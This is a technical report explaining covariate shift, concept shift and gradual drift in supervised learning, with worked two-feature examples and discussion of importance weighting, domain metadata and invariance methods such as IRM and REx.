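# Concept shift and covariate shift under gradual drift and across discrete domains

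## What are covariate shift and concept shift, and what makes a change gradual?

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples, each of which pairs an input X (such as an image, a patient record, or the text of an email) with a correct output, or label, Y. The model then predicts Y for unlabelled inputs. The usual theory assumes that new examples come from the same probability distribution as the training examples, but often they do not. Customers grow older and laws change, so a model that was accurate on last year's data may be less accurate on this year's. Such a change in distribution is generally called dataset shift or distribution shift. When examples arrive in order, as a stream, researchers mostly call it concept drift.

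Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, and concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Either can happen abruptly or gradually, though the field's vocabulary makes this easy to miss. When a change is gradual, every example comes from a slightly different distribution than the one before it.

### The two parts of a joint distribution

The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of input and label. It always splits into two factors:

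P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) is how often each input occurs. P(Y | X) is how probable each label is, given the input.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on images from sunny days. Images taken in snow look different, so P(X) changes, but what counts as a car stays the same.

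Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). The most cited survey of the field, *A survey on concept drift adaptation* by Gama, Zliobaite and colleagues (2014), uses "concept drift" primarily to mean a change in the relation between input and target. A typical case in the survey is a person who follows an online news stream. The distribution of incoming articles may stay the same while the reader's interests change, so that an article that was interesting last year no longer is.

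Concept shift can affect only some inputs. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which criminals invent a new form of fraud. This changes the probability of the label "fraud" only for transactions that resemble the new scheme, while older kinds of fraud look the same as before.

Both definitions compare P(Y | X) before and after the change at the same input, so that input must occur in both distributions. If the training data contain no snow, P(Y | X) for snowy images is undefined in the training distribution, and no comparison is possible. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) addresses this by matching inputs in the old distribution to inputs in the new one, then comparing the labels of each matched pair. It matches them by optimal transport, which is roughly the way of moving one distribution onto the other with the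 least total movement.

A third named case is label shift, in which P(Y), the overall frequency of each label, changes while P(X | Y), the distribution of inputs within each label, stays fixed. Seasonal illness is an example. Suppose that 80% of flu patients at a clinic have a cough, against 20% of its other patients, and that flu accounts for 10% of visits in autumn and 30% in January. The cough rate within each group stays the same, but the share of all patients who cough rises from 26% to 38%, and the chance that a coughing patient has flu rises from 31% to 63%. In terms of the factorisation above, label shift has changed both P(X) and P(Y | X).

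Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, point out that the joint distribution factors both as P(Y | X) · P(X) and as P(X | Y) · P(Y), and that a change in any one of these four pieces forces a change in at least one other. Webb and colleagues give the example of a factory that makes products a and b in equal numbers, with 10% of each defective. The manufacturer then halves product a's defect rate to 5%. In the first factorization, only P(Y | X) has changed, because the products are still made in equal numbers. In the second, both pieces have changed. The overall defect rate has fallen from 10% to 7.5%, and product a's share of the defective items has fallen from a half to a third. Knowing that the label frequencies changed is therefore not enough to tell which of the shifts took place.

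### The names, and where they conflict

The term "covariate shift" comes from a 2000 statistics paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira, which studied models whose inputs have a different distribution in training than in use. The data-stream literature calls covariate shift "virtual drift" and concept shift "real drift". The word "real" may mislead, so Gama and colleagues explain in a footnote that it marks one type of concept drift, and that the other types are concept drifts too.

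Bayram and colleagues collected the terms used over two decades and found that researchers often give the same change several names and also use one name for different changes. Some authors use "concept shift" to mean a changed P(Y | X), as here, while others use it for any sudden change. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), who present *CaDrift*, a generator of artificial data streams, use the term for any change in the distribution over time. They call a changed P(Y | X) "distributional shift", which most readers would take to mean any change in the distribution.

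The definition of "virtual drift" also varies between papers. Bayram and colleagues require P(Y | X) to stay fixed, while *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) applies the term to changes in P(X) without that condition. Most papers use "prior probability shift" to mean a change in P(Y), but Webb and colleagues give it as another name for a change in P(Y | X).

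Webb and colleagues tried to clear this up by calling any change in P(X) covariate drift and any change in P(Y | X) class drift, adding the word "pure" when the other factor does not change. Without "pure", both terms can apply to the same stream. Covariate shift in the strict sense is pure covariate drift. Webb and colleagues also reject a condition in some earlier definitions, that covariate shift exists only where the inputs cause the label. They argue that in most real tasks some inputs cause the label and the label causes others, and that many learning methods use only the correlations anyway. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* uses the newest and plainest names, "X shift" and "Y|X shift".

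### What changes, and at what pace

In ordinary English, "shift" sounds sudden and "drift" sounds slow. For this reason, Read (2018), in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation*, would have preferred to keep "shift" for sudden changes, but followed the existing literature and called every case drift. Both words are used for sudden and gradual changes, so neither reliably indicates the pace.

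Covariate shift can be sudden. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) discusses microscope images of cells whose stain colours differ between hospitals, though whether a cell is cancerous does not depend on the stain. When a model is first used at a new hospital, the colours in its input images change immediately. Covariate shift can also be gradual, as when the age and income of a business's customers slowly change (an example from Webb and colleagues).

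Concept shift can also be sudden or gradual. Webb and colleagues mention tax law as a sudden case, since a return that was compliant one day may not be the next if a new rule takes effect on a fixed date. Barboza and colleagues describe a gradual case, in which a patient who keeps taking a drug may build up resistance to it, so that the same dose has less and less effect on the same person.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) constructs its test data so that the type of shift and its schedule over time are separate choices. The schedule sets α_t, the intensity of the drift at step t. For covariate drift, α_t controls how strongly an image transformation such as blur or colour change alters the input, while the label stays the same. For gradual concept drift, the input stays the same, and with probability α_t the example gets a different label according to a fixed relabelling of the classes.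 Both types of drift can follow the same schedule.

Much of the work on robustness to distribution shift leaves out time. It groups data by domain, also called an environment, which is a single joint distribution that many examples come from, such as the data from one hospital. Robey and colleagues define covariate shift as variation in P(X) across a set of domains, and concept shift as variation in P(Y | X) across them. Neither definition puts the domains in order. The learner trains on a finite number of these domains, and some methods use them to look for a relation common to them all. *Drift Happens* (2026), an empirical study of how robust neural network designs are over time, observes that earlier work has largely focused on static or domain-level shifts and has given limited attention to sequential drift.

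### Three patterns of change over time

Read gives a compact notation for the patterns. Let θ_t be the parameters that determine the distribution at step t, and let A and B be two distinct concepts, which in the stream literature means two distinct joint distributions.

In an abrupt change the stream follows A up to some moment τ and B from then on:

θ_t = θ_A for t < τ, and θ_t = θ_B for t ≥ τ

In an alternation between two concepts, each example comes from one or the other, and the new one gradually takes over:

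θ_t = θ_B with probability α_t, otherwise θ_A, where α_t goes from 0 to 1

In a smooth change, the concept itself moves by a small step each time and passes through intermediate states:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} + δ_t, with every δ_t small

In this report, gradual drift means a smooth change, in which the distribution moves a little at every step. Read, like much of the stream literature, calls this "incremental" and uses "gradual" for an alternation between two concepts. According to Souza, Reis and colleagues (2020) in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, the two concepts remain distinct and stationary during the alternation, whereas a smooth change passes through several intermediate concepts between the first and the last.

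The definition of gradual drift in Webb and colleagues is closer to the sense adopted here. They choose a distance D between distributions and call a drift gradual if, throughout the transition, the distributions at times t and t + ν are never further apart than some limit μ:

D(t, t + ν) ≤ μ

Theoretical work often sets an upper bound on how much the concept or the distribution can change from one example to the next. This bound is called the drift rate, written Δ.

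Even when the size of each step is bounded, the steps can go in any direction. Webb and colleagues call a drift "incremental" only if it is a steady progression, with the distribution always moving away from the old concept and towards the new one. Because a drift can also change direction, they distinguish its magnitude, the distance between its start and end, from its path length, the total distance covered. If the distribution returns to where it started, the magnitude is zero, but the path may be long.

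Whether a change counts as abrupt depends on how long the transition takes. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* describes a drift by its start and end points and calls the difference its width, which is zero for an abrupt drift. Webb and colleagues are less strict. They call a change abrupt if the transition takes no longer than a duration the analyst chooses for the application, so a stock-market crash would normally count as abrupt and a recession would not. They also noticed that the standard definitions tacitly assume periods of stability before and after each drift. Without such periods, it is hard to tell a run of small abrupt changes from one extended drift. This assumption is important for gradual drift, because a drift that never pauses has no stable concept and nothing that corresponds to a domain with many examples. The benchmark framework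 covers abrupt drift and alternation but not smooth change, which the paper acknowledges is relevant.

There has been some debate about whether alternation and smooth change really differ. Webb and colleagues conclude that they do but that they overlap, and their formula makes the overlap visible. Under alternation the distribution at time t is a mixture of the old and the new one:

P_t = (1 − f_t) · P_A + f_t · P_B

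If f_t rises smoothly and the source of each example is drawn independently, P_t also changes smoothly, even though every example comes from one of only two sources. Alternating between the sources differs from a smooth change in two cases. First, the alternation may run in blocks, as when technicians replacing a sensor switch the old and new units on and off in turn during testing, so the data jump back and forth. Second, the intermediate states of a smooth change may not be mixtures of the two sources. For example, if a straight boundary between two classes slowly rotates, the halfway state has one clean boundary at the middle angle, whereas a mixture of the first and last boundaries gives contradictory labels to points between them.

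Read also concludes from the notation that a drifting stream is always in some sense a time series, although examples are usually assumed to be independent. Once the concept has changed from A to B, examples of A stop coming, so recent examples carry information about what comes next. The proof treats the current concept as an unknown random quantity. Someone who knew the exact course of the drift could still treat the examples as independent draws from known, different distributions. A learner does not know the course of the drift, so Read's point holds for a learner, and shuffling the data destroys information.

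### An example with two features

A small artificial example illustrates the definitions. The label Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and two features, V and S, are also each 0 or 1. V matches the label with probability 0.75 throughout, while S matches it with probability p, which falls over time from 0.9 to 0.1. V and S are independent given the label. The set-up resembles ColoredMNIST, a benchmark of coloured handwritten digits in which the correlation between colour and label varies between domains. Robey and colleagues cite this benchmark as a case of concept shift. V corresponds to the digit's shape and S to its colour.

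Consider the input V = 1, S = 0, where the features disagree. It occurs together with label 1 when V is right and S is wrong, which has probability 0.5 × 0.75 × (1 − p). It occurs together with label 0 when V is wrong and S is right, which has probability 0.5 × 0.25 × p. The sum of the two is the frequency of the input, and dividing the first by the sum gives

P(Y = 1 | V = 1, S = 0) = 0.75(1 − p) / [0.75(1 − p) + 0.25p]

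The same calculation for all four inputs, at the start, the middle and the end of the drift, gives these values:

| Input | Frequency at p = 0.9 / 0.5 / 0.1 | Probability of label 1 at p = 0.9 / 0.5 / 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| V = 1, S = 1 | 0.35 / 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.96 / 0.75 / 0.25 |
| V = 1, S = 0 | 0.15 / 0.25 / 0.35 | 0.25 / 0.75 / 0.96 |
| V = 0, S = 1 | 0.15 / 0.25 / 0.35 | 0.75 / 0.25 / 0.04 |
| V = 0, S = 0 | 0.35 / 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.04 / 0.25 / 0.75 |

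Changing the single number p changes both the input frequencies, P(X), and the label probabilities, P(Y | X). Covariate shift in the strict sense requires a fixed P(Y | X), so the example shows concept shift together with a change in the inputs. In looser usage, it shows both shifts at once.

The inputs change only in how often V and S agree, which falls from 70% of examples to 50% and then to 30%. Each feature still equals 1 half the time, whatever the value of p, so monitoring the features one by one won't reveal the change.

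A change in P(Y | X) also does not always change the best prediction. At V = 1, S = 0, the more probable label is 0 while p is above 0.75 and 1 once p falls below it. As p falls from 0.9 to 0.75, the label probabilities change at all four inputs, but the best prediction at each stays the same. At the inputs where the features agree, the best prediction changes at p = 0.25.

Any of the three patterns can take p from 0.9 to 0.1. It can drop in one step, or it can fall linearly by 0.0001 per example over 8,000 examples, which is gradual drift with a very low drift rate. Or the stream can alternate, with each example coming from either the p = 0.9 distribution or the p = 0.1 distribution. In this example, the last two patterns can be identical. The joint distribution is linear in p, so a mixture with weight α on the p = 0.1 distribution is the same as a single distribution with p = 0.9 − 0.8α.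 If each example's source is chosen independently at random and α rises linearly, no test on the data could distinguish the alternation from the smooth decline.

All of this assumes that the model uses both features. If it uses only V, there is no shift, because P(V) is constant and the label agrees with V 75% of the time throughout. If it uses only S, there is pure concept shift, because P(S) is constant but the probability p that the label matches S changes. The choice of inputs therefore determines whether the same stream contains a change in both P(X) and P(Y | X), in P(Y | X) alone, or in neither. A feature like V, whose relation to the label is the same at every time or in every domain, is called an invariant feature, and one like S is called a spurious feature. An unrecorded variable can similarly produce concept shift because it is missing from X.

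Adding an input can also turn concept shift into covariate shift. Suppose each example has a domain index, a recorded number that gives its position along the drift. Here the index can be the time t. If the model takes V, S and t as inputs, then P(Y | V, S, t) is a fixed function, because t determines p. Only covariate shift remains, because later examples have later values of t, which the training data do not contain.

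## What does each kind of shift do to a trained predictor?

A classifier's error rate depends on how likely it is to be wrong on each input and how often each input occurs. Covariate shift changes only how often the inputs occur. Concept shift changes which labels are probable for a given input, so a prediction that used to be correct may become wrong.

### Covariate shift and the best prediction

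The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error for a given distribution, chooses the most probable label at each input:

f*(x) = the label k that maximises P(Y = k | X = x)

P(X) does not appear in this formula, so covariate shift does not change the best prediction for any input that occurs in both the old and new data. A model that has learned the best prediction for every input needs no correction. Its error rate may still rise if a larger share of the new inputs are hard to label, but no other model would do better on them.

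Covariate shift does harm when the model is too simple to be right about the whole input space, or when the training data contain few or no examples from the region where the new inputs fall. An example of the first case is adapted from *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025). Each input is a single number. Type A inputs lie between 0 and 2 and are labeled positive above 1. Type B inputs lie between 4 and 6 and are labeled positive above 5. The model can use only one threshold. If 90% of the training inputs are type A, the best threshold is 1. The model then labels every type A input correctly and calls every type B input positive, which is wrong half the time, for a total error of 5%. If the mix later reverses to 10% type A and 90% type B, the error rises to 45%, although no input's correct label has changed. A threshold of 5 would now have an error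 of 5%.

A model with a separate threshold for each range could avoid all of these errors, but it would need enough type B examples to place the second threshold accurately, and with none it would have to guess. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a startup that some of its writers had advised. The startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men, and it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but they differed in age, hormone levels and much else besides the disease. The data contained few or no healthy older men, and the chapter describes conventional methods as unlikely to correct this.

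Even when the old and new inputs overlap, a learner can need a very large number of examples. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a theorem by Ben-David and Urner about a learner that has labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled ones from the new. The theorem assumes favourable conditions, in which every input is at least half as common in the old distribution as in the new, and a single labelled example from the new distribution would be enough to find a rule with no errors there. Without that label, the learner needs at least √(0.6N) examples in the worst case to get an error below 10% with 90% probability, where N is the number of distinct possible inputs. For inputs made of 40 yes/no features, that is about 810,000 examples. The theorem does not assume that similar inputs have similar labels, so an old label helps only when the same input appears again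 among the new ones. Real data usually have more structure.

### Importance weighting and its cost

When the training data contain at least some examples of every kind of new input, a learner can correct for covariate shift by giving some examples more weight than others. The average loss on the new distribution is

Σ P_new(x) · P(y | x) · loss(x, y)

summed over all inputs and labels. Multiplying and dividing by P_old(x) gives

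Σ P_old(x) · P(y | x) · [P_new(x) / P_old(x)] · loss(x, y)

This is an average over the old distribution, with each example weighted by w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x). The derivation uses the same P(y | x) for both distributions, so it holds only under covariate shift. Shimodaira proposed these weights in the 2000 paper on covariate shift. *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) calls the method importance-weighted empirical risk minimisation.

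In the threshold example, type A inputs get a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 and type B inputs get a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. The weighted training error is then 45% with the threshold at 1 and 5% with the threshold at 5, so training selects 5, the right threshold for the new mix.

In practice the weights are unknown, but a learner can estimate them without any new labels. Dive into Deep Learning mixes equal numbers of old and new inputs and trains a logistic regression, a basic classifier that outputs probabilities, to tell them apart. If the classifier's output makes an input three times as likely to be new as old, that input's weight is 3. A learner can also cap the weights. The procedure cannot help with inputs that never occur in the old data, because their weight would be infinite and there is no training example to apply it to.

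Weighting also makes the result noisier, since a few examples with large weights dominate the average. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, of which 900 are type A with weight 1/9 and 100 are type B with weight 9. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 8,111, so n_eff is 1,000² / 8,111, or about 123, roughly 12% of the actual number of examples. If the split had been 99% to 1% before the reversal, n_eff would have been about 1% of the actual number.

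*JAWS* (2022) provides some evidence that effective sample size is a good measure of how much variability weighting adds. It uses weighting to build prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the true value with a chosen probability. As the covariate shift grew, the share of true values inside the intervals stayed about the same on average but varied more. When unshifted data was cut to the same effective sample size, the share varied by almost the same amount.

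A common remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power λ between 0 and 1, where λ = 0 means ordinary training and λ = 1 means full weighting. With λ = 1/2, the weights in the example become 1/3 and 3, and the effective sample size rises from 12% to 36% of the data. But the two types then count equally in training, when they should count for 10% and 90%. In the threshold example, the two thresholds tie at this weighting, so any λ below 1/2 would select the wrong one. *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* (2019) proposes a different way to reduce the noise, which is to fit a regression first and apply the weights only to its errors.

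The problem gets worse as the number of features grows. If two independent features each undergo the 90/10 reversal, their weights multiply and the effective sample falls to about 1.5% of the data. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) therefore recommends selecting features before weighting. This is sensible if the discarded features have no bearing on the label, but removing features that do can turn covariate shift into concept shift, because the relation between the remaining features and the label may differ between the old and new data.

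Weighting is most useful when the model is too simple to fit both types. A model that can fit both will learn the correct answers from unweighted data, given enough examples, and weighting the data only adds noise.

### Why unlabelled inputs cannot correct concept shift

Concept shift changes the best prediction for a given input. In the two-feature example from the previous section, V matches the label with probability 0.75 throughout, while S matches it with probability p, which falls from 0.9 to 0.1. At p = 0.9, the best rule is to predict whatever S indicates, which is right 90% of the time. At p = 0.1, the same rule is right only 10% of the time. More training data from the start of the drift would not help, because the model has already learned the best rule for that period. Importance weighting would not help either. Inputs where V and S disagree go from 30% of the data to 70%, so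 they get a weight of 7/3. But the old labels at those inputs still match S more often than V, so the weighted model makes the same predictions.

A learner that sees new inputs but no new labels cannot, in general, correct for concept shift. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of everything people used to call a cat now being called a dog, and vice versa. The images are the same as before, so the learner cannot detect the change from them.

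Without further assumptions, no learner can guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss on the new distribution. Let T1 and T2 be two possible new distributions with the same P(X) and opposite labels, so that P(Y = 1 | x) in T2 is 1 minus its value in T1. The learner gets the same labelled old data and the same kind of unlabelled inputs in both cases, so it has no basis for choosing different classifiers. If its classifier has error e on T1, it has error 1 − e on T2, and one of these is at least 50%.

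The two-feature example contains such a pair. In T1, V matches the label with probability 0.75 and S with probability 0.1. In T2, these probabilities are 0.25 for V and 0.9 for S. In both, each feature equals 1 half the time and the two features agree in 30% of examples, so the inputs have the same distribution. But for every input, the more probable label in T1 is the less probable one in T2. A predictor that outputs the opposite of S is right 90% of the time in T1 and 10% of the time in T2.

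### Assumptions that remove the obstacle

A learner can sometimes adapt without new labels if it knows some of what stays fixed. Suppose it knows that V still matches the label 75% of the time and that V and S are still independent given the label. This rules out T2. V and S then agree with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, so an agreement rate of 30% means that p is 0.1, and the learner can use this to work out the new best predictions.

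A more common assumption of this kind is label shift, which keeps the distribution of inputs within each label fixed. In the clinic from the previous section, 80% of flu patients and 20% of other patients have a cough. If 38% of all patients have a cough in January, the share q with flu satisfies 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.38, so q is 30%. Dive into Deep Learning describes the same calculation for any reasonably accurate classifier. The learner measures how often the classifier gives each prediction for each true label on old data, counts the predictions on new data, and solves for the label frequencies in the new data. The calculation fails if the new data contain a category that the old data lacked.

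Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, consider a hidden variable that affects both the inputs and the outcome. They assume a linear model:

X = ΘZ + ΔE + W

Y = ⟨β, X⟩ + ⟨c, E⟩ + U

E is a hidden variable whose distribution differs between the old and new settings. Z is another hidden variable, whose distribution stays the same, U and W are noise, and the remaining symbols are fixed coefficients. Since E affects X, the best linear predictor uses X partly as a stand-in for E, and X is a better stand-in when E varies more. For example, let X = E + W and Y = X + E, where W has variance 1. The best coefficient on X is then 1 + Var(E) / (Var(E) + 1), which is 1.5 when E has variance 1 and 1.8 when it has variance 4. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues point out that Shimodaira's weights do not correct for this change in the best predictor, which comes from the greater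 spread of E.

The method also assumes that E affects the inputs only along directions that Z does not affect. A predictor that uses only Z's directions has the same best coefficients in both settings. Unlabelled data help to find Z's directions, because the amount by which the inputs vary along E's directions differs between the settings. The method therefore minimises the error on the old data plus a penalty for using directions in which the old and new inputs differ. The resulting predictor is more stable, but it loses any predictive information in the other directions. It also depends on the linear model being right, which cannot be confirmed from unlabelled inputs.

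A few labelled examples from the new distribution would rule out T1 or T2 directly. Knowing that the change is slow can also help, as a later section explains.

### What information about the domain can add

Another approach is to tell the model which domain an example comes from. Zhu and colleagues study a learner that has labelled data from several domains and must make predictions in a new one without labels, a problem called domain generalisation. They assume that each domain D comes with metadata M, which describes the domain incompletely. If each domain is a person who labels texts, for instance, M could be that person's age. They then compare the lowest possible error with three amounts of information:

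R_pool = 1 − E[max_k P(Y = k | X)], with no domain information

R_DI = 1 − E[max_k P(Y = k | X, M)], with partial information ("DI" means domain-informed)

R_full = 1 − E[max_k P(Y = k | X, D)], with full knowledge of the domain

Extra information cannot make the best classifier worse, so R_pool ≥ R_DI ≥ R_full.

All three are equal if a single classifier is best in every domain, which Zhu and colleagues call the universal Bayes classifier condition. Metadata then cannot lower the best possible error. The condition holds under covariate shift and when the domains have no inputs in common, since one function can then give the right answer for each domain. It can also hold under mild concept shift, as in the two-feature example while p falls from 0.9 to 0.75. Zhu and colleagues think the usual image benchmarks satisfy the condition, which would explain why few methods beat ordinary training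 on pooled data on them.

For cases where the best classifier does vary, they prove that metadata lower the best possible error by a minimum amount:

R_pool − R_DI ≥ γε/2

Here γ is a lower limit on the gap in probability between the most probable label and the runner-up, for every input and every value of the metadata M. ε measures how much the best prediction depends on the metadata. If two values of M are drawn independently from those that occur with a random input, the best predictions under the two values must differ with probability at least ε.

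The proof compares the informed classifier with the pooled one. At a given input, let π be the probability that their predictions match. Two independent draws of M both give a match with probability π², so the informed predictions from the two draws differ with probability at most 1 − π², which is at most 2(1 − π). The informed classifier therefore differs from the pooled one at least half as often as two draws differ from each other, so with probability at least ε/2. When the two classifiers differ, the pooled one's chance of being right is lower than the informed one's by at least γ.

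In the two-feature example, suppose half the data come from a domain with p = 0.9 and half from one with p = 0.1, and M indicates the domain. The best predictions in the two domains are opposite at every input. Each input is more common in one domain than in the other, by 70 to 30, so two draws of M for the same input differ with probability ε = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The smallest gap between the two label probabilities is 0.75 − 0.25, so γ = 0.5. The guaranteed gain is 0.5 × 0.42 / 2, or 10.5 percentage points. The actual gain is 15 points. S matches the label only half the time in the pooled data, so the best pooled rule follows V and has an error of 25%. A classifier given the domain follows S where p = 0.9 and predicts the opposite of S where p = 0.1, for an error of 10%.

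The guarantee is fragile because a single input with two equally probable labels makes γ zero. A second theorem avoids this by averaging the margin over the cases where the two classifiers disagree. Both results concern the best possible classifiers, so they do not show how much data a learner needs to find those classifiers.

These theorems are compatible with the impossibility argument because Zhu and colleagues assume that the new domain comes from the same population as the training domains, so what the learner found about how metadata relate to labels still applies. M can even be a set of unlabelled inputs if the training domains show how a domain's inputs relate to its labelling. If the metadata are a date and the data keep drifting, every new date lies outside the training range and the same-population assumption fails.

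### How much metadata helped in experiments

Zhu and colleagues compared a model trained on pooled data with one that also received metadata, on three tasks:

| Task | Metadata | Accuracy, pooled | Accuracy, with metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a text, as rated by a given annotator | Personal profile of the annotator | 49.1% | 90.5% |
| Star rating of an Amazon review | 20 other reviews by the same person, without ratings | 72.2% | 73.4% |
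| Objects in images (PACS), large CLIP model | Short description of the image style | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| The same, large DINOv2 model | The same | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| The same, large DINOv3 model | The same | 95.4% | 96.2% |

The sentiment result is by far the largest, but it does not show that a profile predicts how a new person will label a text. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same dataset contains 60,654 labels from 1,481 annotators. Zhu and colleagues had 59,235 training examples and 1,419 test examples, which add up to 60,654, and their training set includes 1,481 annotators. Every annotator in the test set must therefore have labelled training examples too. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a split of the same size from this dataset and states that the same annotators appear in both parts.

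The profile has twelve fields, including age, race, income, education, politics and where the person grew up. Many annotators probably have a unique combination, so the model could use the profile to identify individuals whose habits it had already learned. Orlikowski and colleagues tested for this on this dataset and four others, using a profile with four fields. For annotators in the training data, the profile improved predictions somewhat, but a plain ID number improved them much more. The profile helped mainly with annotators whose combination was unique. It made almost no difference for new annotators.

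Recognising individuals may not account for the whole 90.5%. Deng and colleagues trained the same base model, BERT, with a learned representation of each annotator and reached only 64.6%. Zhu and colleagues trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) instead of three, and at a higher learning rate, which may explain part of the difference. In any case, the profile in this experiment is close to full knowledge of the domain, so the result is weak evidence of how well a learner would do with the partial information it would have in a new domain.

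The Amazon experiment is a better test because all 1,334 reviewers in the test set were new. The metadata raised average accuracy by 1.2 points, though the pooled model's accuracy varied by about 1.1 points between runs. Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, which measures how the model does on people it predicts poorly, rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. Average accuracy also rose, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, when Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with small classifiers on top of frozen language models, so the gain seems to be real but small.

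PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. One classifier should be able to handle all four styles, so the theory predicts that metadata can help only a model that is too simple to do so. In the threshold example, a model that knows an input's type can move its single threshold to suit that type and make no errors. The benefit should disappear as models become more capable, and for CLIP it fell from 0.4 points with a small model to zero with a large one. The DINOv3 results fit this prediction less well, since the gain was 1.6 points for the small model, 2.7 for the medium one and 0.8 for the large one.

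## Why do invariance methods assume a finite set of domains?

A model that is given each example's domain can adjust its predictions to that domain. Invariance learning instead compares labelled data from several domains and uses only the features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them, in the hope that this relation will also hold in a new domain.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand on green pasture and most of the camels stand in deserts, so the classifier can rely on the landscape and then fail on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows are on pasture in one and 90% in the other. Because the link between cows and pasture differs between the countries, a learner that compares them can detect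 that the link is spurious. Shuffling all the photographs together removes this evidence.

The two-feature example works the same way. Suppose S matches the label 90% of the time in domain A (p = 0.9) and 80% in domain B (p = 0.8), while V matches it 75% of the time in both. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ordinary training on the pooled data, relies on S because S matches the label 85% of the time overall. That rule fails once p is low, so an invariance method should rely on V instead.

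### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues split the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Let R_e be the average loss, or risk, in domain e. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is then the problem

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training domain e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w

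The sum runs over the list of domains, and the constraint applies once per domain. If the best use of a feature differs between two domains, no single w can be best in both, so Φ must exclude that feature.

Checking the constraint directly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for each domain. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ] over Φ

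The slope shows whether the risk in domain e would fall if all of the model's outputs were slightly larger or smaller. It is zero in every domain only if the same scale is best everywhere. The weight λ sets how much a nonzero slope matters relative to accuracy.

The two-feature example shows how a second domain helps. Code V, S and the label as −1 or +1, use squared error, and let the prediction be aV + bS. With m = 2p − 1, the slope is zero when

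2a² + 2b² + 2abm − a − 2bm = 0

In a single domain, the solutions form an ellipse, and almost all of them use S. A second domain has a different m, and subtracting its equation from the first leaves 2b(a − 1) = 0, so b = 0 or a = 1. Setting a = 1 gives 1 + 2b² = 0, which has no solution. So b must be zero, and a is 0 or 1/2. The only predictor left, apart from the one that always outputs zero, is V/2, which ignores S.

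*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) turns the same problem into a game with one player per domain. Each player chooses a classifier to lower the risk in its own domain, but the prediction is the average of all the players' classifiers. The equilibria, where no player can lower its risk by changing only its own classifier, correspond exactly to the invariant predictors. The proof covers any finite number of domains. The paper also notes that a finite set of domains may have invariant predictors other than the one based on the causes of the label.

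### Comparing the risks themselves

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, minimises the largest risk in any training domain:

minimise max_e R_e

This also protects against every mixture of the training domains, because the risk on a mixture is an average of the separate risks and cannot exceed the largest of them. It does not protect against distributions outside those mixtures. In the example, following S gives errors of 0.10 and 0.20 in the two domains, and following V gives 0.25 in both. GroupDRO selects S because its larger error, 0.20, is lower than 0.25.

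In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), Krueger, Caballero and colleagues proposed a way to extrapolate beyond the training domains. Risk extrapolation, or REx, assumes that later changes will resemble the differences between the training domains but may be larger. Its minimax version takes the worst case over weighted combinations of the training risks, where the weights add up to 1 but some may be negative. A weight of 1.5 on domain B and −0.5 on domain A gives p = 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75, where S and V both have an error of 0.25. If the method allows more extreme weights, S has a higher worst-case error than V, so the method selects V.

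Krueger and colleagues found a second version, V-REx, simpler and more effective. It adds a penalty on the variance of the risks:

minimise Σ_e R_e + β · Var(R_1, …, R_m)

With error rates in place of the loss, the two rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Error in A | Error in B | Sum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow S | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.0025 |
| Follow V | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

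The objective is 0.30 + 0.0025β for S and 0.50 for V, so V wins only if β is more than 80.

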